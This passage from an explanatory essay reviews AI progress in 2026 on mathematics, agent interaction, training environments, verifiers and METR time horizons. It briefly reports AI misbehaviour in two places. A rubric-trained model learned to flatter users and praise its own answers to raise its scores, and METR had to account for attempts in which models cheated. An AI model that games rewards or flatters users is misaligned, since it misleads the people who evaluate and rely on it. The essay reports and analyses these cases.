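OpenAI's most celebrated October result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model proved that none of them lie beyond a certain distance from that line. The result did not come from the standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of compute. They also consider the formal version unusually trustworthy, because its statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of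 the function. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from the October release. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2009 for polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. They conjectured that unless the value hardly varies, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it, where "substantial" depends only on the polynomial's degree. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

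In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Its research system ran an internal Claude model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) trusts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have read and understood it.

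Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried the problem and failed. If so, a search lasting days succeeded after one of about three hours had failed. But the two companies used different models, and Aaronson does not know what the research system added to Claude. A fair test would give the same Claude model the same number of tokens without the research system, and nobody has published one.

### The elliptic-curve records

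The search for complicated elliptic curves shows more clearly what people can contribute. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. This one has the solution x = 3, y = 5, from which a standard construction produces infinitely many others whose coordinates are fractions. Its rank is 1 because that one solution generates the rest. A curve of rank 30 needs 30 independent starting solutions, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

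Finding such a curve is hard, but a computer can easily check one, so the problem is well suited to a large search. The computer puts the proposed solutions into the equation and calculates whether they are independent.

The record rank of an elliptic curve rose from 28 to 29 in 2024, its first increase in 18 years. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reported in September 2026 that Claude had beaten the record within days. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* gives the new curves' ranks as 30 and 31. A month later, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a rank of at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced.

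Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, covered the contest in November under a headline about "AI's current limits". The AI-assisted searches that raised the record all used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts from a family of curves that are certain to have many independent solutions, then looks within the family for members that have even more. In effect, Elkies supplied the method for generating candidates, and AI sped up the search. Verification was fast and exact, and compute was plentiful, but progress was still limited by a shortage of better ideas about where to look.

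### Finding a proof is now cheaper than formalising it

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the cost of finding these proofs and translating them into Lean. The estimates are highly uncertain because companies publish few details.

| Task | Problems with data | Average operations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 |
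| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |

Writing a proof in Lean took about eight times as much compute as finding it. This reverses the usual generation-verification gap, but only because someone has to write the formal version before Lean can check it. For Navier–Stokes, the search took 88 hours and the formal proof took 17, which fits the usual pattern.

The $110 figure also excludes failed attempts. In October the model attempted almost 11 problems for every one that yielded a result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and the October problems were like Binder's nine, each result cost about $1,200 including failures.

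The Navier–Stokes problem took about 24,000 times as much compute as the average solution, but only about a tenth of what it takes to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A company that can afford to train such models can also afford some searches of this size.

Binder also ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the top 100, 32 have been solved in the past six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

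| Rank | Share solved per year, 1975–2025 | Number solved since May 2026 | Annual rate since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets rather than how hard it is, and a few of the proofs may be wrong, but the change is far too large for either flaw to explain.

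Among Binder's 300 most-mentioned problems, about 20% of the AI solutions were explicit counterexamples, compared with about 25% of the solutions that people found over the previous decade. These data don't support the idea that AI is simply good at trying huge numbers of examples until one disproves a conjecture.

The timing suggests that stronger models mattered more than better search. Lean, tree search for proofs and FunSearch's method all existed by 2023, but no comparable wave of discoveries came until much stronger general models arrived. Most of those models' results did not need the older search designs. Companies also had far more compute for long reasoning by then, so longer search inside the model may explain part of the progress.

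### How far can mathematics stand for other fields?

Mathematics has several advantages that few other fields share. An attempt at a problem consists entirely of text, so a model can make thousands of attempts without a laboratory. People have already refined the famous problems into precise statements and agreed that they are worth solving. A correct proof also stays correct when conditions change.

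Checking proofs is still difficult. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Formal proofs reduce the need for this review but do not remove it, because someone still has to read the statement being proved. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean specialists support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

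People also want more from mathematics than a list of true statements. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas or leave that work to AI as well. Proof checkers and larger searches don't measure whether anyone has understood a proof.

The finding most likely to carry over to other fields is that a model can do long, original work without an outside verifier correcting each step. That could help wherever careful reasoning gets most of the way to an answer. The low cost of sorting good results from bad ones will not carry over as easily. At Binder's average price, trying to write Lean proofs for all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems would cost less than $4 million. If a model proposed 4,000 medical treatments and about 370 of them worked, identifying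 those by testing every treatment in a $10 million trial would cost $40 billion and take years.

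## What does interaction add that longer thinking cannot?

Interaction gives a model observations that are in neither its parameters nor its prompt, the only sources that longer reasoning and repeated attempts draw on. A model can sometimes prove a theorem by thinking alone, but it cannot work out whether a hotel has a free room on Friday, however long it thinks. Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience rests on a similar idea.

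Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, express the limit on thinking with an inequality from information theory:

I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; Θ, X)

A model that only rereads its work cannot learn more about the right answer than its parameters and prompt already reveal, because its review draws on nothing else. Repeated attempts have a different limit, because even a perfect verifier can only choose among the answers the model writes. An outside observation can get past both limits if the model uses it to write the next attempt.

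However, the inequality does not account for the work of drawing conclusions. A number determines its prime factors, so a prompt that contains the number contains all the information about them, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. The same is true of a theorem and its proof, which is why OpenAI's model could make so much progress in mathematics by thinking. Li and Shi accept that the inequality limits information rather than quality, and they treat their experiments as the real evidence. Running a program is an intermediate case, because a model could in principle work out what its code does by tracing every step, but running the code is quicker and more reliable.

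### More steps or longer thoughts?

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares using tokens for longer thinking with using them for more interaction. It tests both on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The model was always Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and it always had the same six actions, such as clicking, typing and going back. It could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

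Researchers gave an agent the chance to take more steps by asking it to think again whenever it declared a task finished. It reversed that decision about a quarter of the time. In one case, the agent identified that it had only found an address it was supposed to change. The success rate rose from 23.8% to at least 28%. Making the agent think longer before each action raised it only to about 26%. Sampling several possible actions and taking the most common one helped even less, although it used the most tokens.

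The experiment had only 62 test tasks, so the rise from 23.8% to 28% is about three tasks. It also does not fully separate acting from thinking, because the agent with the unchanged address could have noticed its mistake without seeing anything new. Asking too many times made results worse, because the agent began to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Shen and colleagues then trained the agent to use extra steps well by having it imitate its own successful attempts at tasks. With a limit of five steps, it learned quickly but habitually stopped too early. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. Early on, this was because successful attempts often included random clicks, which the training also rewarded. The best method was to raise the limit during training, from 10 steps in the first round to 20 in the second and 30 from the third onwards.

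They repeated the comparison with far more training tasks, on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Step limit during training | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a constant limit of 30 steps made the agent perform worse than it did without training, because it drifted into aimless exploration. The agent trained with a rising limit learned to abandon a recipe that lacked a baking temperature and look for another. It also wrote less before each action. But even with more steps, it did not always use what it saw. When asked for a software project from 2022, it noted that the one it had found was from 2021 and submitted it anyway. Longer thinking might have prevented that mistake.

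### Programming with a fixed number of tokens

Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 15 hard programming tasks with a fixed token budget for each. In the two interactive methods, the model was shown which tests its program had failed and then revised the program. One method used a single agent, and the other used a proposer, which wrote the code, and a reviewer, which turned the test results into a list of faults. When the model instead made repeated attempts, Li and Shi used the same tests to pick the best program, so selection was perfect.

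| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Repeated attempts | 80.0% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Single agent with test results | 57.8% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Proposer and reviewer | 62.2% | 91.1% | 100% |

With the smallest budget, repeated attempts did best, probably because too few tokens were left for revision. Interaction was clearly ahead at 5,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the proposer and reviewer solved two more tasks than repeated attempts did. Longer reasoning also reached 86.7% when Li and Shi divided its budget differently.

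They conclude that repeated attempts had hit a ceiling, but the success rate in the table was still rising at the largest budget. That budget probably allows a few dozen short programs at most, whereas Brown and colleagues saw coverage rise over thousands of attempts. The experiment does show that a model that reads a test result can reach the right program on a much smaller budget than one that keeps writing programs without feedback.

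The model also saw the expected output of the tests it failed, and was then scored on the same tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning details of these tests rather than from writing better code in general. A fairer measure would use separate tests that the model never saw.

Another comparison weakens the claim that a model cannot improve its work without outside information. When the reviewer only reread the code, the number of working programs rose from 10 to 13 out of 15. Adding a linter, a tool that inspects code without running it, also gave 13. Adding the results of running the code gave 14 and used well under half the tokens. The linter didn't help because the faults appeared only when the program ran. Li and Shi generalize that feedback helps only with faults that its source can detect.

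### A screenshot against a measuring tool

The same rule applies to the verifier that scores the result. Li and Shi had one model generate 15 dense scientific figures and a second model judge them from screenshots. The judge passed 14, but a tool that measured the exact position of every element found that 11 of those were broken, with faults such as one title printed on top of another. Li and Shi's abstract describes all 15 figures as visibly broken, but the tool found three of them clean.

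The screenshot cut off anything that ran over the edge, and the judge missed small overlaps. The judge also checked whether each figure had the required content, which the measuring tool did not.

When the measuring tool supplied the feedback, the number of layout faults fell by 40% to 74%.

| Type of work | Average faults before | Average faults after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific figures | 0.57 | 0.15 | 74% |
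| Slides | 1.25 | 0.33 | 73% |
| Web pages | 16.1 | 8.5 | 47% |
| Animations | 16.9 | 10.2 | 40% |

The largest percentage reduction is the smallest in absolute terms, at less than half a fault per figure. Some reduction was certain, because the tool that gave the feedback also did the scoring, and the system kept the version with the best score. However, when a model reading screenshots gave the feedback instead, the slides ended up with more faults than before, so the revisions needed accurate feedback to reduce faults. Li and Shi have not yet tested whether people prefer the repaired versions.

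Interaction made little difference on two other kinds of work, video editing and research reports, because the model already did them well. Its reports were 98% accurate at the first attempt.

### Do longer interactions always help?

MiroThinker is an open-source agent that researches questions on the web. According to MiroMind Team's *MiroThinker* (2025), it can make up to 600 tool calls on one question, compared with fewer than 100 for earlier open models. Reinforcement learning made the 30-billion-parameter version interact for much longer, and its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points on average across four benchmarks.

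The developers attribute the improvement to the longer interaction, but reinforcement learning may also have taught the agent to search and reason better. To separate these effects, they would have to test the trained agent with different limits on tool calls. They also report that some of its extra calls were redundant.

The team's next paper, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), argues more cautiously that longer interaction does not reliably help, because an early mistake can cause errors in every later step. MiroThinker-H1 therefore checks individual steps as it works and, at the end, whether the evidence supports its answer. It scored 88.2% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, compared with 74.0% for the same model without these checks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement was smaller, from 42.9% to 47.7%. The checks use extra compute, so part of the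 improvement may come from doing more work on each question.

These studies are too small, and most of their models too old, for the percentages to be more than weak evidence about current systems. The general finding that interaction helps is better supported, since it holds for websites, code and page layouts, and Li and Shi found similar improvements with GPT-5 and a Qwen model. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 once it had to test its ideas about a game against earlier moves. But these findings don't carry over to problems such as proofs, where the question already contains everything the model needs.

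### Checkable but hard to practise

If interaction is useful, developers will want models to practise it. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that tasks for this practice must be "grindable" as well as have checkable results. A task is grindable if a model can make many attempts at it in parallel, in an environment that starts out the same each time. This requirement combines two of Karpathy's conditions, that a task be resettable and efficient.

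Agents can practice programming at scale because a developer can give a thousand of them identical copies of a project and have them all try to add the same feature. An Amazon purchase is just as easy to check, since the order either exists or does not, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents repeating the same purchase. Shen and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in their experiments, where they had to replace Google with Bing because Google kept testing whether the user was human.

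Patel offers this as an underrated reason why computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, had improved more slowly than coding. Two other reasons he mentions are that models see less visual material in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text.

Models need so many attempts because a long one may reveal only whether it succeeded, which is at most a single bit of information, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out. If the chance of success is p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

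−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, so practice on hard tasks needs especially many attempts.

Business and politics are much harder to practice repeatedly than shopping. A company may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with one decision changed. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. People learn politics without replaying elections, so the obstacle is how much experience current training methods need. AI companies are betting that practice on many checkable tasks will produce a general ability to plan and learn that carries over to such fields. Patel regards this as an open question.

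Grindability is also a matter of degree. MiroMind trained its agent on live web searches, running thousands of attempts at once, even though the web changes and pages sometimes fail to load. It could do this because reading a page usually changes nothing, unlike placing an order or sending an email.

Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, a way for a model to learn from work that nobody can repeat. For example, after a model has spent a week on a project, developers can use the version with access to all its notes and observations as a teacher, and train the original model to make the same predictions without them. The method needs no score from an outside verifier, but the training also passes on the teacher's mistakes, such as a wrong explanation of why a customer was unhappy.

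### Computer use since June

Patel published his argument in June 2026. A month later, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported that the best model completed only 20.6% of the long tasks in OSWorld-V2. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The scores may not be comparable, because Steelman Labs counted only fully completed tasks, and a score with partial credit would be much higher. It is safer to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using OpenAI's own figures. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored about seven points higher and took about 40 minutes.

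Computer use has therefore improved quickly since Patel called it slow, which is consistent with his argument. He had accepted that developers could build copies of common applications for AI to practise on, but this took a great deal of human work at the time. He expected rapid progress once AI could program well enough to build the copies itself.

Developers are now building more of these environments. 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026) describes how Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina use simulated computers to teach models computer use, with some tasks that even Astra gets wrong. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) announced a partnership with a contract-management software company to turn the kind of work its customers do into training tasks. OpenAI says it is working with a small number of such companies. These projects support Patel's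 view that practice environments matter, and suggest that specialised ones still take expert help to build. They do not show how much such environments contributed to Astra, because better pretraining or programming could also explain the improvement.

Agents also still have trouble using the screen. Steelman Labs found that they often avoid clicking by doing the task another way, which may work in a test but not in software that offers no alternative. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, and clicking mistakes were among the common failures.

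### Experiments that take days

A developer can run many copies of an application at once, but nobody can make a cell culture grow a thousand times faster. Suppose a company has 1,000 code sandboxes, which are isolated computers where agents can run programs safely, and each attempt takes ten minutes. Suppose a laboratory can test 96 samples at once, and the cells need three days to grow. In those three days, the company could make 432,000 attempts, while the laboratory could test 96 samples. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and real experiments can be much faster or slower.

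| | Code sandboxes | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at once | 1,000 | 96 |
| Time per attempt | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Attempts per day | 144,000 | 32 |
| Rounds of feedback per year | 52,560 | About 120 |

The sandboxes allow 4,500 times as many attempts per day as the laboratory. With ten times as much compute, the company could run 1.44 million attempts a day, while the laboratory would still manage 32. Building nine more laboratories would raise that to 320, but each result would still take three days. This limits the work to about 120 successive rounds a year, however much equipment is added, and the number of rounds matters because each can use what the last one found.

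Faster thinking shortens only the planning time between experiments. A project with ten rounds, each with one day of planning and three days of waiting for results, takes 40 days. An AI that planned instantly would cut this to 30 days. An AI that still took a day to plan but chose experiments well enough to need only five rounds would cut it to 20.

Choosing tests well can sometimes save far more time. If an engineer has to find the one faulty part among 1,000 and each test takes three days, testing the parts one by one would take about 500 tests on average, or four years. If each test can check half of the remaining parts at once, ten tests are enough, and they take a month.

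Simulation can also reduce the number of experiments. Testing 10,000 possible drugs in the laboratory above would take 105 batches, or 315 days. If a simulation could rule out 95% of them, testing the remaining 500 would take 18 days. Compute would then replace some laboratory work, but the simulation is an imperfect verifier. If it wrongly rejects the only drug that works, the laboratory will never test that drug and nobody will discover the mistake. Testing a few of the rejected drugs would give the developers some idea of how often the simulation rejects drugs that work.

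Patel suggests that future models might build such simulations for themselves, which he calls "dreaming". His example is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had also played for two hours, partly because it played dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Patel considers the idea speculative for most work, for much the same reason that Sutton doubts simulators. In biology, a model would also need real measurements to find errors in its simulation, and in the example above each round of measurements would still take three days.

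## How far has AI advanced where answers are hard to check?

A laboratory experiment may be slow, but its result usually settles the question. No comparable test can settle whether a legal brief is persuasive or a research plan is worth following, and the experts who judge such work often disagree. If checking limits AI progress, models should improve more slowly at these tasks than at mathematics and programming. But developers have built substitute verifiers for these tasks, and some of them work fairly well, which complicates the comparison.

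### Rubrics that a model scores

A rubric replaces one vague judgement with many specific ones. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Each has a weight w, which is negative for harmful content, and a model decides whether the answer meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The score is

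Σ wc / Σ w

where the lower sum includes only the positive weights. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 8 and 5 points, misses one worth 7, and contains an error worth −4. It scores 9 out of 20, or 45%.

Developers can use the same score as a reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write a rubric for each training question, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores. On HealthBench, it did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a model to score answers against a rubric, so the experiment is good evidence that training on rubrics raises rubric scores and weaker evidence that patients would get better advice.

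A rubric also scores only what its writer thought to include. When Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, it learned to open by praising the user's question and to say how good its own answer was. Both habits raised its scores. The researchers fixed this with another rubric that penalised both habits, but they could write it only because they had noticed the problem.

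### Judges trained to explain their verdicts

Developers can instead train the judge. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model a question with two candidate answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and rated each answer v from 0 to 10. Its reward for each rating was

log q if the answer was right, and log(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q = 0.1 + 0.08v

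A judge that rates an answer 10 gets a reward of −0.1 if the answer is right and −2.3 if it is wrong, while a cautious rating of 5 gets −0.7 either way. A judge that is 70% sure an answer is right gets the highest expected reward by rating it 7.5, so the reward encourages the judge to report its real confidence.

This let the judge detect when both answers in a pair were wrong, even if they were identical, which majority voting cannot do. When a 20-billion-parameter model used the judge's comments to write the final answer, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 65% to 71%, or about two problems out of 30. A 32-billion-parameter model gained two points on the same test and lost one on the previous year's. The judge was more clearly useful for reducing compute. The system generated further attempts only when the judge rated the existing ones wrong, and on one test it used a quarter fewer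 tokens than majority voting.

The weakness is in the training data. Garg and colleagues used only questions that a program could mark, so that they would know when the judge was right. They removed proofs, open-ended questions and mathematics problems without a single numerical answer. The judge therefore learned from the problems where a judge is least needed, because a program can already check the answers. It might also be good at judging essays, but the experiment didn't test this.

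### Combining several weak verifiers

Another approach is to combine the scores of many mediocre verifiers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Weaver, in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. Without a supply of answers already marked right or wrong, it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree.

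Three verifiers are enough to show the idea. Let a be the share of a verifier's verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a verifier with 90% accuracy has a = 0.8. Let g₁₂ be how often verifiers 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, and each is as likely to misjudge a good answer as a bad one, then g₁₂ = a₁a₂. The same holds for the other pairs, which gives

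a₁ = √(g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃)

If the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, the three values of g are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The formula then gives a₁ = 0.8, which corresponds to the 90% accuracy, without anyone having marked an answer.

Weaver uses more elaborate statistics, and its results were impressive for 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, averaged 87.7% on a set of mathematics, science and general knowledge tests when Weaver selected from its attempts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.7%, and GPT-4o scored 69.0%. The researchers then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined score, so that checking took far less computation.

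The method depends on the verifiers making their mistakes independently. Suppose the first of three verifiers is right 90% of the time, and the other two are copies of one that is right 60% of the time. The copies always agree, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and the first verifier's at 58%. Real verifiers learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, though they are not exact copies. Weaver's developers also tested it on questions with known answers, which is how they could tell that it worked.

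### Proofs that a model criticises itself

DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that writes proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. A correct final answer is not enough here, since a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. The training worked as follows:

1. Experts graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade.
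2. A verifier could predict a low grade correctly and still invent the fault. So DeepSeek trained another checker to judge whether the faults were real, and made this part of the verifier's reward.
3. The generator wrote a proof followed by a critique of it. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the proof and the rest on the critique, so admitting a fault paid better than denying it.
4. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. The system checked each new proof many times, confirmed the faults it found, and used the results to train the next verifier. By the last rounds this had replaced the human graders.

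The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. At its most intensive setting, it worked with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks per round. Its developers used computing power to improve the checking, then used the improved checking to make the generator better.

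The method still began with expert grades, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. But two good lawyers may grade the same brief very differently, which leaves the verifier without a stable standard to learn. A model may also be unable to detect a certain kind of error, whether writing or checking. The false-positive ceiling applies to such errors no matter how many checks the system makes.

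### The gap is not the same for every task

All these methods assume that a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Whether this is true depends on the task and, for facts, on how often they appeared in the model's training data.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. One invented fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, so for a time a model might reliably accept Hoibalbali as the cure but fail to name it when asked. With enough repetition, recall usually caught up. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to recall a fact much sooner than the ability to recognise it.

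Leading models showed the same pattern with real data. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall past share index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, or to confirm a given value. The models could neither recall nor confirm values that had very little coverage in their training data. They could confirm but not recall values with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for values with a lot. Self-checking therefore helps with facts that have moderate coverage, because it cannot supply a fact that a model has hardly seen and adds little for one that it knows well.

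The researchers found a different problem when they retrained models on a new answer, which was that the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The retraining text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and most real news does not either. A model trained on news of a new prime minister may still confirm that the previous one is in office, and asking it nine times will not correct the error.

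For research on the web, the size of the gap depends on how hard the question is. Zeng and colleagues counted the calls to a search tool that models needed to find an answer and to check one. Dividing the first by the second gives these ratios:

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| K2 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

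On GAIA, a set of more everyday research tasks, checking an answer took K2 almost as many calls as finding it. The gap between finding and checking is large on BrowseComp partly by design. Its question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question with several conditions, so a candidate answer is easy to test against each one. Someone who asks for a report on the causes of a recession supplies no such list of conditions. The ratios also compare only the number of calls to the search tool and don't measure how often the check was right.

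### Time horizons on checkable tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress on tasks that a program can score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR times people on many tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve such as

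P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 90% of three-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours, and 25% of 81-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 27 hours.

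When METR introduced the measure, the horizon h doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

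The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. METR found in June 2026 that the estimated horizon can also depend heavily on how it counts attempts in which a model cheated.

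The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI. A model could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes part of the early growth less impressive but hardly affects the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

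### Work that people have to judge

Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower level. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Yet the researchers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If both statements are true, a model can pass the bar without producing a useful design.

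Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September, one of the five tasks used a set of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. A program can compare a model's answers with those ratings, but the ratings are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them may be wrong or may have found a point the raters missed.

Programming allows a closer comparison, because the same code can be tested automatically and judged by people. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to add to the project as it stood. It lacked documentation, came with too few tests, or was badly organised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

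FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The 2025 model's score of zero came from a different set of tasks, so the two results don't measure a rate of progress. But the 2025 model is very unlikely to have scored close to 49% on FrontierCode 2.0. AI has clearly improved on some qualities of code that a project's own tests do not cover.

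Other employers are less satisfied. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

### A growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results above are evidence of a gap, but whether it is growing depends on how one measures it.

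Suppose that models are always 18 months behind on open-ended work compared with easily checked work, and that their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, doubles every 3.6 months for both. Eighteen months is five doublings, so the horizon for open-ended work is always 1/32 of the horizon for checkable work. In March 2025, the horizons would have been one hour for checkable work and two minutes for open-ended work. By November 2026, they would be about 47 hours and 1.5 hours. The difference would grow from less than an hour to more than a day, although the delay stayed the same. Anyone who predicts that open-ended work will fall further behind therefore needs evidence that the delay is getting longer.

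*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current doubling time, that puts performance on internal work about a year and a half behind the benchmark-based estimates. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict, which would mean the delay is growing. However, four months is a short period, and the benchmark-based horizons are estimates rather than measurements. Tasks inside a company also depend on knowledge of its code and plans, which a new human employee would lack too.

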